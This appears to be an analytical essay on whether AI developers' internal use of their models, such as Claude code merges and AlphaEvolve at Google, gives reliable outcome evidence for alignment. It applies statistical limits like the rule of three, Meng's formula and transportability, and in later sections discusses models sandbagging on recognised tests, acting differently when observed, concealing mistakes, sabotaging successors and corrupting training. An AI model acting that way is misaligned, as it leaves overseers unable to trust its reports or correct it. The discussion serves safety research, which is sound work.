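# Internal Use of AI at AI Developers as a Source of Real Outcome Data

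## What internal use is and what counts as an outcome

The companies that build large AI models are also among their heaviest users. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models write and review software, and at some of these companies models also run experiments, prepare training data and test other models. This use often begins weeks before anyone outside the company has access. Internal use means use of a model by the developer's own staff and automated agents, whether or not the developer has released it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and other tools. Outside use means use by customers, the public or partner organisations.

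Writers on AI regulation often define internal use more narrowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, so a model no longer counts once it is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" because it leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company while customers use them too. Its own definition covers only "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or core infrastructure. Neither limit is much help to someone who wants to learn from consequences. An engineer can learn as much from a model's mistakes the day after its release as the day before, and a company lawyer can learn from a bad contract that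 a model drafted, even though that work is not a privileged task.

Internal use is attractive as evidence because staff are still there to see how the work turns out. When an engineer at the developer merges AI-written code (adds it to the company's shared codebase), the code runs on the company's own machines and colleagues have to deal with its failures. If a member of the public gets similar code from a chatbot, by contrast, the developer may never learn whether it worked.

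### How much developers use their own models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to its essay on the automation of AI research, *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged there as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it said Claude had written over 90% of code contributions in September. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the company does not define a "contribution" in the filing, which could be a line, a single change or a set of changes. Nor does it state how much of the generated code goes live without human edits.

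These two numbers are not good evidence of a ten-point rise in four months. The May figure counts lines merged to production, the systems people rely on, and Anthropic calls it conservative because its method for attributing lines to Claude has gaps. The company's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more, using a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

In *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes the company as "customer zero" for its own technology. He reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous fall. OpenAI's agent Codex accounts for 99.8% of the weekly output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) generated inside the company, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). That figure reflects which AI product the staff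 use, not how much of OpenAI's code AI writes. It includes use well beyond engineering, since the legal, finance and recruiting departments switched to Codex as their main AI tool around April 2026.

At the prices customers pay, Anthropic's internal use of Claude has been worth more than the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay, since April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports both findings from an amended version of the filing.

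All of these measure volume. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for code "contributed" per engineer in the third quarter. A developer with numbers like these has a very large sample of AI work, but the numbers don't measure whether the work turned out well.

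The head start over outside users can be long. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, is a well-documented case, with dates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied it:

- Shortly before 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment, the first time it had done so before wide internal use. The aim was some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.
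- On 24 February, staff got access to a first early version.
- On 7 April, 42 days later, the model went to selected partner organisations, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. The general public got no access.

Apart from outside testing, experience with the model came from Anthropic's own work for six weeks. That work included some actions by early versions that the company judged problematic enough to publish. Even after 7 April, outside use covered only one field. Some of what staff learned was about earlier snapshots of the model, which differed from the one the partners received.

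### Iterative alignment and fast takeoff

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Much of this work is iterative alignment, in which developers deploy models, observe their failures and correct the next version. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this principle "iterative deployment" and states that if AI progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use.

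The method depends on people giving the model real work, something going wrong, and someone noticing. The developer then has to find the cause, change the training or the safeguards, and check in further use that the change helped. The method doesn't work if nobody notices the failure, and if the damage is irreversible, there may be no next version to correct.

Internal use can supply the failures that start this process. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole task runs and then restored limited access.

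A fast takeoff would make this method harder to use. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability within months or less, with AI systems doing the research that drives the change. The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea, an intelligence explosion, in the 1960s. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, sets out the classic version, a software feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, which is then better at designing AI. No one has observed a fast takeoff, and researchers disagree on whether one will happen. Anthropic writes that AI systems cannot yet design and build their successors on their own, and that they may never do so, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Alignment is the part of that scenario the company is least certain about. Rare misbehaviour in today's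 models could compound as models build their successors.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was competitive advantage, because a company that sells a model able to speed up AI research also speeds up its rivals. Researchers in ten interviews mentioned computing power, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

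The reasons to expect developers to release their best models are mostly financial. Developers need revenue and investors, and holding back their best product is expensive. Some interviewees also thought that governments would step in. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer on whether companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, half expected them to and a fifth expected public release. These are informed guesses from a small group. The researchers invited 182 people and recruited many of the participants because of their publications or thinking on the subject.

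One interviewee expected a middle course, in which a company keeps its strongest model for itself and sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Outside use would continue, but it would yield experience with a different model. The same problem can arise even if a company means to release everything, because it still has access to the newest model first. If successors arrive quickly, outside users will mostly be working with an older one.

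Kwon and Casper note that outside deployment produces reports from users, analysis by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, and that purely internal deployment produces none of these. They are concerned that regulators cannot see inside developers, but the developer lacks the same information. It still has its tests, which run in settings built for testing, and the experience of its own staff and agents. In a takeoff that happens inside developers, that experience would be the main remaining evidence of what the models do in real work, and shorter gaps between models would leave less time to gather it.

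### Proxy signals and outcome signals

Experience of real work must also include information about its results. An outcome signal is information about what happened as a result of a model's work, such as a service failing or another team replicating a result. A proxy signal is a stand-in for the outcome, such as a passed test, a user's thumbs-up or another model's evaluation.

Take an invented case. Some customers of an AI developer pay twice, because the billing software repeats a payment request whenever the reply comes late. An engineer asks a model for a fix. Evidence about the fix then arrives in roughly this order:

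1. The code compiles, which means that the computer can translate it into a program. This is a proxy signal, and a weak one, since a program that charges everybody three times would compile as well.
2. The tests pass. This is still a proxy signal. Tests cover the situations that somebody thought of, and if the same model wrote them, they may rest on the same misunderstanding as the fix.
3. A reviewer approves the change. This too is a proxy signal. A competent reader has found nothing wrong, but the code has not yet handled a payment.
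4. The service runs for a month and no customer pays twice. This is an outcome signal, because it concerns the thing the engineer wanted. It can still mislead if late replies were rare that month, or if nobody would have noticed a double charge.
5. A year later, an engineer who had no part in the fix can still understand the code and change it safely. This is an outcome signal about a cost that a month of smooth running cannot reveal.

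All the evidence up to and including the reviewer's approval is a forecast of how the code will behave in service. Developers have many of these forecasts because they are easy to produce and arrive within minutes or days. Outcome signals arrive only after the code has been in service long enough for the outcome to occur.

Anthropic's definition of good code matches the end of the list: the code works, and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Much of the company's evidence that Claude's code works is still proxy evidence. It includes success rates for coding sessions, which come from an automated judge, a model that rates the work or conduct of a model. Here the judge is also Claude. It counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The success rates therefore don't reflect bugs that surface after the session, such as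 one found three weeks later.

Such bugs do occur. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. All of those bugs had reached production despite the checks then in place. The same essay reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The lower error rate is a favourable outcome signal because it reflects how the running service behaved after the fixes.

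Research work has the same gradation. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of a defined performance gap they closed. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The score is a proxy for finding a method that works in general, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

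Whether a signal is a proxy depends on what one wants to know. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times. The measured speed is the outcome for someone who needs that program to run fast, but it is a proxy for someone who wants to know how much faster real training runs will become. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a measure of the speedup in real training runs.

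### Are the outcomes real, and do they carry over?

How much a developer can learn from internal use depends on whether the outcomes are real and whether they carry over to other uses. An outcome is real if someone observed what followed from the model's work, rather than only a test result, an approval or a rating. A developer usually wants to draw a conclusion about a target population, the set of uses it cares about, which may include hospitals, schools and people asking for advice. Coverage is the extent to which the kinds of use in that population also occur in the sample. A company's own engineering covers software work well and most other uses thinly or not at all.

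Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while The Next Web reports usage of roughly 17% among organisations and under 1% among individuals. Kwon and Casper also note that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Customers get versions with refusal training, filters and narrower permissions. Each setting can therefore produce failures that cannot happen in the other.

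Whether data records real outcomes is a separate question from how many kinds of use it covers. The billing fix that held up for a year is a real outcome, but it is evidence about billing software at one company. A million thumbs-up ratings from the public would cover far more kinds of use, but would not show whether the advice people liked was any good.

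## What a narrow, low-stakes sample can show in theory

How much a developer can conclude from its own use of a model depends on the target population. If the question is whether the model will damage the developer's infrastructure or corrupt its experiments, internal use is the target population, because the work that could cause such harm happens there. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview dealt with a risk of this kind. A company that logs and checks nearly all its internal sessions (individual conversations or agent runs) has little left to estimate. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary reports. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% is much weaker evidence. The developer still has to extrapolate to future use, since next month's sessions may involve new tasks or wider permissions.

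Internal use is an unrepresentative sample of outside use. *Data integration in causal inference* distinguishes generalisability, where the people studied are a subset of the target population, from transportability, where the two groups overlap only partly or not at all. A developer that reasons from its staff to its customers has a transportability problem. The internal record contains no customer sessions, so the developer has to argue that customer sessions similar to its internal ones would have similar outcomes.

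### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has logged 10 million internal sessions and found none in which the model deleted data without permission. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result, known as the rule of three, puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

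Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

Ten million sessions give a far tighter bound than any of those series, but outside use is far larger than a surgeon's practice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At a rate of 3 in 10 million, a billion outside sessions would produce an expected 300 failures. The clean internal record is compatible with any number up to that, and this limit holds only if the failure rate is the same outside as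 inside.

The bound can be too low even for internal use. If an agent runs the same nightly job five million times, those sessions are closer to one observation than to five million independent ones. The bound is also too low if some failures go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If staff and monitoring software notice only one failure in ten, the same 10 million sessions show only that the rate is below 3 in a million, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion sessions.

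The rule also needs a definition of the failure, but a developer may worry more about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that the next input produces a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound changes as results come in, and testing can stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. No useful bound can be set before testing, because there might be a great many kinds of failure, each so rare that testing would reveal almost none of them. The method requires inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so a bound from internal sessions doesn't cover customers whose inputs differ.

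Statisticians have also criticised the rule of three for ignoring what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Combining a prior centred on the old agent's risk with the data from the 167 patients lowers the bound to 0.11%. A developer could use the previous model's record in the same way. This is reasonable for failures the two models are likely to share, but much less so for failures that depend on an ability the older model lacked.

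Winkler and colleagues add that a cautious bound can lead to a risky decision. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their own estimate, which used expert knowledge of the test, was 5.3%. Similarly, if a monitoring system has never raised a false alarm, a developer that assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record could be too quick to dismiss the first alarm.

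A clean record is also less informative about rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result shifts the odds between the hypothesis that a model has a certain failure rate and the hypothesis that it has half that rate. By its formula, 10 million clean sessions halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4 failures per 10 million sessions. For much rarer failures, the record barely distinguishes the model from one with half the failure rate.

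### Coverage

Suppose now that 60% of outside use consists of things nobody at the developer does with the model. Let r be the failure rate on the other 40%, the part that internal use shares, and assume that this rate is the same inside and outside. Let u be the unknown failure rate on the rest. The overall outside rate is then

0.4r + 0.6u.

Since u is a rate, it is between 0 and 1, and the internal record doesn't narrow it further. The outside failure rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.4r to 0.4r + 0.6. With r at 3 in 10 million, that range is from practically zero to 60%.

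The economist Charles Manski proposed this way of handling missing data in 1989. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that nobody observed, so more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. With a hundred times as many coding sessions, we could estimate r more precisely, but the width would still be 0.6.

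Bounds like these show how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions, but they have long been considered too wide to use. Nobody believes that a model on general release fails in 60% of sessions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because the results were so conservative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a middle course, which is to assume that the unobserved average differs from the observed one by no more than a stated amount. If r is 1% and the developer assumes that the uncovered uses fail at most 5 percentage points more often, the outside rate is at most 4%.

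A margin of 5 percentage points works for common failures but is useless for rare ones, for which the developer would need something like a maximum ratio between the two failure rates. If the uncovered uses fail at most ten times as often as the covered ones, the outside rate is at most 6.4r, and the 300 possible failures in a billion sessions become 1,920. The internal sessions provide no support for the factor of ten, so the developer would need other evidence for it, such as experience with earlier models or a trial with outside users.

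### The cost of reweighting

A developer is better off if its staff use AI at least a little for everything that outside users do. It can then reweight the internal sessions so that each kind of use counts as much as it does outside. For example, if 98% of its 10,000 internal sessions are coding and 2% are personal advice, but outside use is 40% coding and 60% advice, it can weight the coding sessions to count for 40% of the total and the advice sessions for 60%.

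| Kind of use | Internal sessions | Share inside | Share outside | Weight per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9,800 | 98% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Personal advice | 200 | 2% | 60% | 30 |

The weight is the outside share divided by the inside share. Each advice session now counts about 73 times as much as a coding session, so chance differences among 200 conversations dominate the estimate. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen sessions that would give an equally precise estimate. To get it, they divide the actual number by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here 1 + CV² is about 18.2, so the 10,000 sessions are worth about 550. (The formula assumes that outcomes vary about equally in both kinds of use.)

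The loss is greater for failures that have not yet happened. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a work on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. With no failures in 200 advice sessions, the rule puts the failure rate for advice below 1.5%. Since advice makes up 60% of outside use, the reweighted outside rate could be as high as 0.9%. Applying the rule to all 10,000 sessions without weights would have given an upper limit of 0.03%.

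Reweighting also assumes that advice sessions at the developer resemble those outside it. Two hundred engineers asking how to word a difficult email are a poor guide to a billion people asking about divorce or chest pain, even if both kinds of session are logged as "personal advice".

### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for what happens when selection is related to the outcome in ways that nobody has corrected for. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average, meaning the sample average minus the true population average, as

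error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having a high value of the outcome. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if selection has nothing to do with the outcome.
- f is the share of the population that is in the sample.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. An outcome that hardly varies is easy to estimate from any sample.

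The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any method of selection. The sample must be part of the population, so here the population is all use of the model, and internal use is a fraction f of it. The recorded outcomes must also be correct, because the formula does not account for errors such as staff marking a bad answer as good. The formula applies to the plain average, but Meng also gives a version for weighted data.

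From the formula Meng derives an effective sample size of about

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

The formula for effective sample size uses the fraction of the population in the sample and how strongly selection is tied to the outcome, but not the actual number of observations. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are worth about as much as a random sample of 400. Although small, the correlation corresponds to Trump supporters being 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond when only 1% of people respond at all. In a tied race, the sample would show Trump at 47.5%.

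Suppose a model has a billion sessions and 10 million of them are internal, so f is 1%. If ρ, the correlation between a session being internal and having the outcome being measured, is 0.05 in either direction, the effective sample size is about 4. For example, suppose 30% of all sessions leave the user with a wrong answer and ρ is −0.05, meaning such sessions are less common inside the developer. The internal record would then show a rate of about 7%. A random sample of four sessions would typically miss the true rate by about as much.

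This example works only for common outcomes, because Meng shows that the outcome's frequency limits how strong the correlation can be. With f at 1%, a correlation of −0.05 is possible only if at least about 20% of sessions have the outcome, so the effective sample size of 4 doesn't apply to rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million sessions, and always outside the developer, Meng's formula gives an effective sample size of about one million. The result would be nearly the same if the developer had logged 100 million internal sessions. The internal record would show a failure rate of zero however long it got, while the rule of three would give an ever smaller upper bound on the failure rate. More data would therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

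A developer cannot calculate ρ from its internal record, because every session in that record is in the sample. Pollsters learn the true value after an election, and Meng suggests using the correlations from one election as a guide to the next. A developer could similarly follow up a random sample of outside sessions after each release, compare the results with its internal record, and use the gap as a guide for the next model. This assumes that outside use lasts long enough to measure and that the gap stays roughly the same from model to model.

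### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask what someone has to know before applying a result from one population to another. They start with a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, a researcher can estimate the overall effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects using New York's age distribution. This is the same operation as reweighting coding and advice sessions.

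In the next example, the researchers record language skills instead of age. Skills don't influence the treatment's effect, but they are correlated with age, which does. Skills differ between the two cities. If the cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs to be adjusted. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so collecting more of the same data can't settle whether to adjust the result, and the researchers have to know why the populations differ.

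A developer's logs could easily lack the information needed to correct for differences between internal and outside users. Suppose that experienced users catch a model's mistakes and beginners don't, and that the logs record only prompt length. Long prompts inside the company may come from experienced engineers who specify the task carefully, while long prompts outside may come from beginners who paste in everything they have. The failure rate for long prompts would then be different outside, and weighting by prompt length would not correct for it.

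To make such assumptions explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams. These are charts of causes and effects, with an extra marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker amounts to claiming that the mechanism is the same. If every variable has one, nothing carries over. For internal and outside use, one marker clearly belongs on the mix of tasks, and reweighting can deal with that if the coverage is there. Others belong on the user's expertise, the model's permissions and the filters around it. The most troublesome marker would point at the outcome itself, for instance because an error that a colleague would have caught reaches a patient. In that case, no reweighting of internal sessions gives the outside rate, and the developer has to measure it outside. (Much of the theory concerns experiments, but Pearl and Bareinboim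 note that it can also help to transfer findings between observational studies.)

Many of the methods listed in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* depend on two conditions, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability means that, after the researcher adjusts for recorded differences, people in the two populations would respond alike. Positivity means that every kind of case in the target population had some chance of appearing in the study. Having staff use the model for more kinds of work improves positivity, but it doesn't improve exchangeability if they still work like AI engineers.

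Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss proxy signals, which medicine calls surrogate endpoints. Cholesterol may predict heart disease well in a trial. Once it is accepted as a proxy, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and it may no longer predict heart disease as well in patients taking the new drugs. A developer that finds that passing tests is a good predictor of reliable code, and then trains its next model to pass tests, has the same reason to check whether the prediction still holds.

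### Low-stakes decisions

Iterative alignment requires the developer to notice failures and correct them before they do serious damage, which is less demanding than estimating a failure rate. *Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when this can work. A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

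When the stakes are low, the developer can train the model on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate difficult cases. If the kinds of input change, the model may do badly until the developer collects its errors and retrains it. Because each error does little harm, the total harm in that period is small too. A narrow initial sample is therefore a temporary problem, provided the developer keeps collecting data as the use widens.

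Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, d the most that any one decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the model has learned from an error. (Christiano writes ρ for d, which has nothing to do with Meng's correlation.) The goal is for the system to lose, compared with an aligned model, no more than an amount proportional to

d × k × √T.

Because of the square root, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system stays in use. With 10 million decisions, a delay of 100 decisions and at most one unit at stake each time, the expression comes to about 316,000 units, or 0.03 per decision. If a single decision can lose 10 million units, as much as all the decisions in the first case combined, the expression exceeds 3 trillion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

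Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for convex problems, in which the training error has a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour. The argument also assumes that the developer can tell how good each decision was. In practice it often has only proxy signals, and a model that learns from those can get steadily better at passing tests without its work improving as much. Christiano adds that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small changes, none of them alarming, can together cause things to go badly wrong.

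Much internal use fits the low-stakes condition reasonably well, since staff can revert a faulty code change or restore a deleted test database from a backup. But Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly, and internal agents may have permission to start training runs. Internal use therefore includes some of the highest stakes, and the developer should treat sessions with that permission as a separate population.

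Success under low-stakes conditions is weak evidence of how a model will handle rare, irreversible decisions, because an irreversible error may leave no chance to retrain. Averages also hide the problem, since a model could have an excellent average record after handling 10 million tasks perfectly, then destroy something irreplaceable on the next one.

Even a very long record may contain no evidence about whether a model is safe. In Kaur's analysis, which covers any procedure that might bring out a failure, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an unsafe model would fail than a safe one. If both would behave identically in the observed sessions, a clean result is no evidence of safety. For example, fixing a date-formatting bug gives a model no opportunity to seize resources or sabotage its successor. A model willing to do those things would presumably fix the bug just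 as a trustworthy model would, so even ten million such fixes would not show which kind of model made them.

A later commenter on Christiano's post was ready to declare the low-stakes problem solved in practice, and also observed that AI risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about correcting ordinary errors and still leave open how to handle rare, irreversible ones.

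### Could one mechanism explain both?

One argument for generalising from routine to high-stakes decisions is that the model would use the same weights to run a power grid as it uses to fix bugs. If it reports its mistakes honestly in ordinary work because training has given it a general tendency towards honesty, that tendency should also operate when the stakes are high. People judge each other in this way, as when a manager promotes a reliable employee. Christiano's post makes the related argument that finding a good training objective probably requires a way of knowing what the model knows, which would also help against treacherous behaviour, where the model in some sense knows that something is wrong.

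In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the objection is that the selection diagram needs no marker on the mechanism that produces the model's conduct. Shared weights don't establish this, because one network can contain many mechanisms, some of which operate only in certain situations. For the objection to hold, high stakes must not activate a mechanism that is inactive in routine work, such as a response to the chance of escaping oversight. The model's conduct must also not depend on whether it believes it is at the developer and under observation. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. If a model settles on one policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, further tests mostly show the same policy again, and so would further internal sessions if the model could recognise them.

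The developer also has to know how conduct in one setting relates to conduct in the other. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attempts something similar for rare failures. In direct tests, 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't give an estimate of it. The ALE method takes a model that has had extra training on secure examples and makes its failures more common by reversing the change that training made to the model's scores for possible next words. It counts failures before they become so common that the count levels off, then uses that count to estimate the rare rates that direct tests could not measure. But ALE alters the model itself, and it counts the same failure whose rate it estimates. To get from internal bug fixes to a decision about critical infrastructure, a developer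 would need an equally regular relationship between two different situations, which none of these works establishes.

The one-mechanism argument is stronger when internal use turns up a failure. If staff can reproduce a case in which the model concealed a mistake, they know it can do this, and outside users have reason to worry even if their work is quite different. Kaur points out that clean results cannot show that a model is incapable of a failure, because a model capable of a very rare failure will nearly always produce the same clean record as one that is not.

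## Evidence from records of engineering and research work

AI developers keep detailed records of their engineering, including code changes, transcripts of sessions with a model, incident histories and measurements of running systems. Anthropic and Google have published figures from their records. Some describe what happened after a model's work was put into use, but many are only ratings or counts.

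### Repairs to running systems

The best evidence of outcomes in Anthropic's essay is a thousandfold drop in one class of errors after Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026. The essay gives no figures for other classes of error, so some of the fixes could have caused problems elsewhere. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a human four years, but Anthropic also presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done. If so, the fixes made the service more reliable but did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

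In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

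Reproducing the crash is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation, which would have been a proxy signal. If jobs fail with the flag on and run with it off, and nothing else has changed, then the flag matters. But this is one incident that Anthropic picked as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often Claude investigates a crash without success.

Both cases benefit from features of engineering that most other work lacks. Engineers can run the same software twice with only one change. Servers already record errors and crashes because operators need that data. The effect of a change often appears within hours, and staff can revert it if it is bad. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job can't try both options and may not know for years whether the advice was good.

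Even within engineering, the records probably overrepresent easily checked work. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers and found that they tended to give Claude tasks they could verify quickly or where mistakes mattered little. Models have improved a lot since then and staff now delegate harder work, but the records still cover only the tasks people chose to delegate.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

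Google has published some of the best-documented physical results. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the agent uses good candidates as examples for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses of the agent on Google's own computing systems.

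One was scheduling in data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are half idle, so the spare processor capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines that could take a given job. Let x be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and y the share of its free memory. The formula it found gives the machine a score of

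−(x + y + x/y + y/x),

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The sum x/y + y/x is smallest when x and y are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. A machine on which the job needs half of each scores −3. If the job needs 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, the score is about −10.1, because most of the memory would be left stranded.

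During the search, the scores came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout confirmed that the simulator had been an accurate proxy and that the formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year, which is long enough to be used on a wide range of workloads. The risk was small because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. A bad formula would have wasted capacity but would not have sent jobs to machines that couldn't handle them.

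Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel for training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, and timed each candidate on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, using input sizes collected from the kernel's users. The team held back half of those sizes to check the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These two figures imply that the kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of training time. Novikov and colleagues do not state whether they measured the 1% on a full training run or calculated it.

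A verified improvement may also make no difference to the final product. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was correct. But Novikov and colleagues add that the software used later in chip design found the same saving independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve's work.

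Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports the latest internal results. They are less thoroughly documented, so they are harder to grade.

| Use | Reported result | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's large database | 20% less data written to storage per request | An outcome if it comes from the live database, but Google does not describe the measurement |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | An outcome for storage space, with no information on speed or reliability |
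| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work, where people had needed months | A measure of effort, which leaves open how well the rules perform |
| Next-generation TPU | Google built an unusual circuit design into the chip | A proxy, because engineers accepted the design before the chip had a service record |

AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that solves power-flow problems, raising the share for which it found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. This share is a proxy for the reliability of the electricity grid. Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist at Google Cloud, says the grid work has shown potential in simulations.

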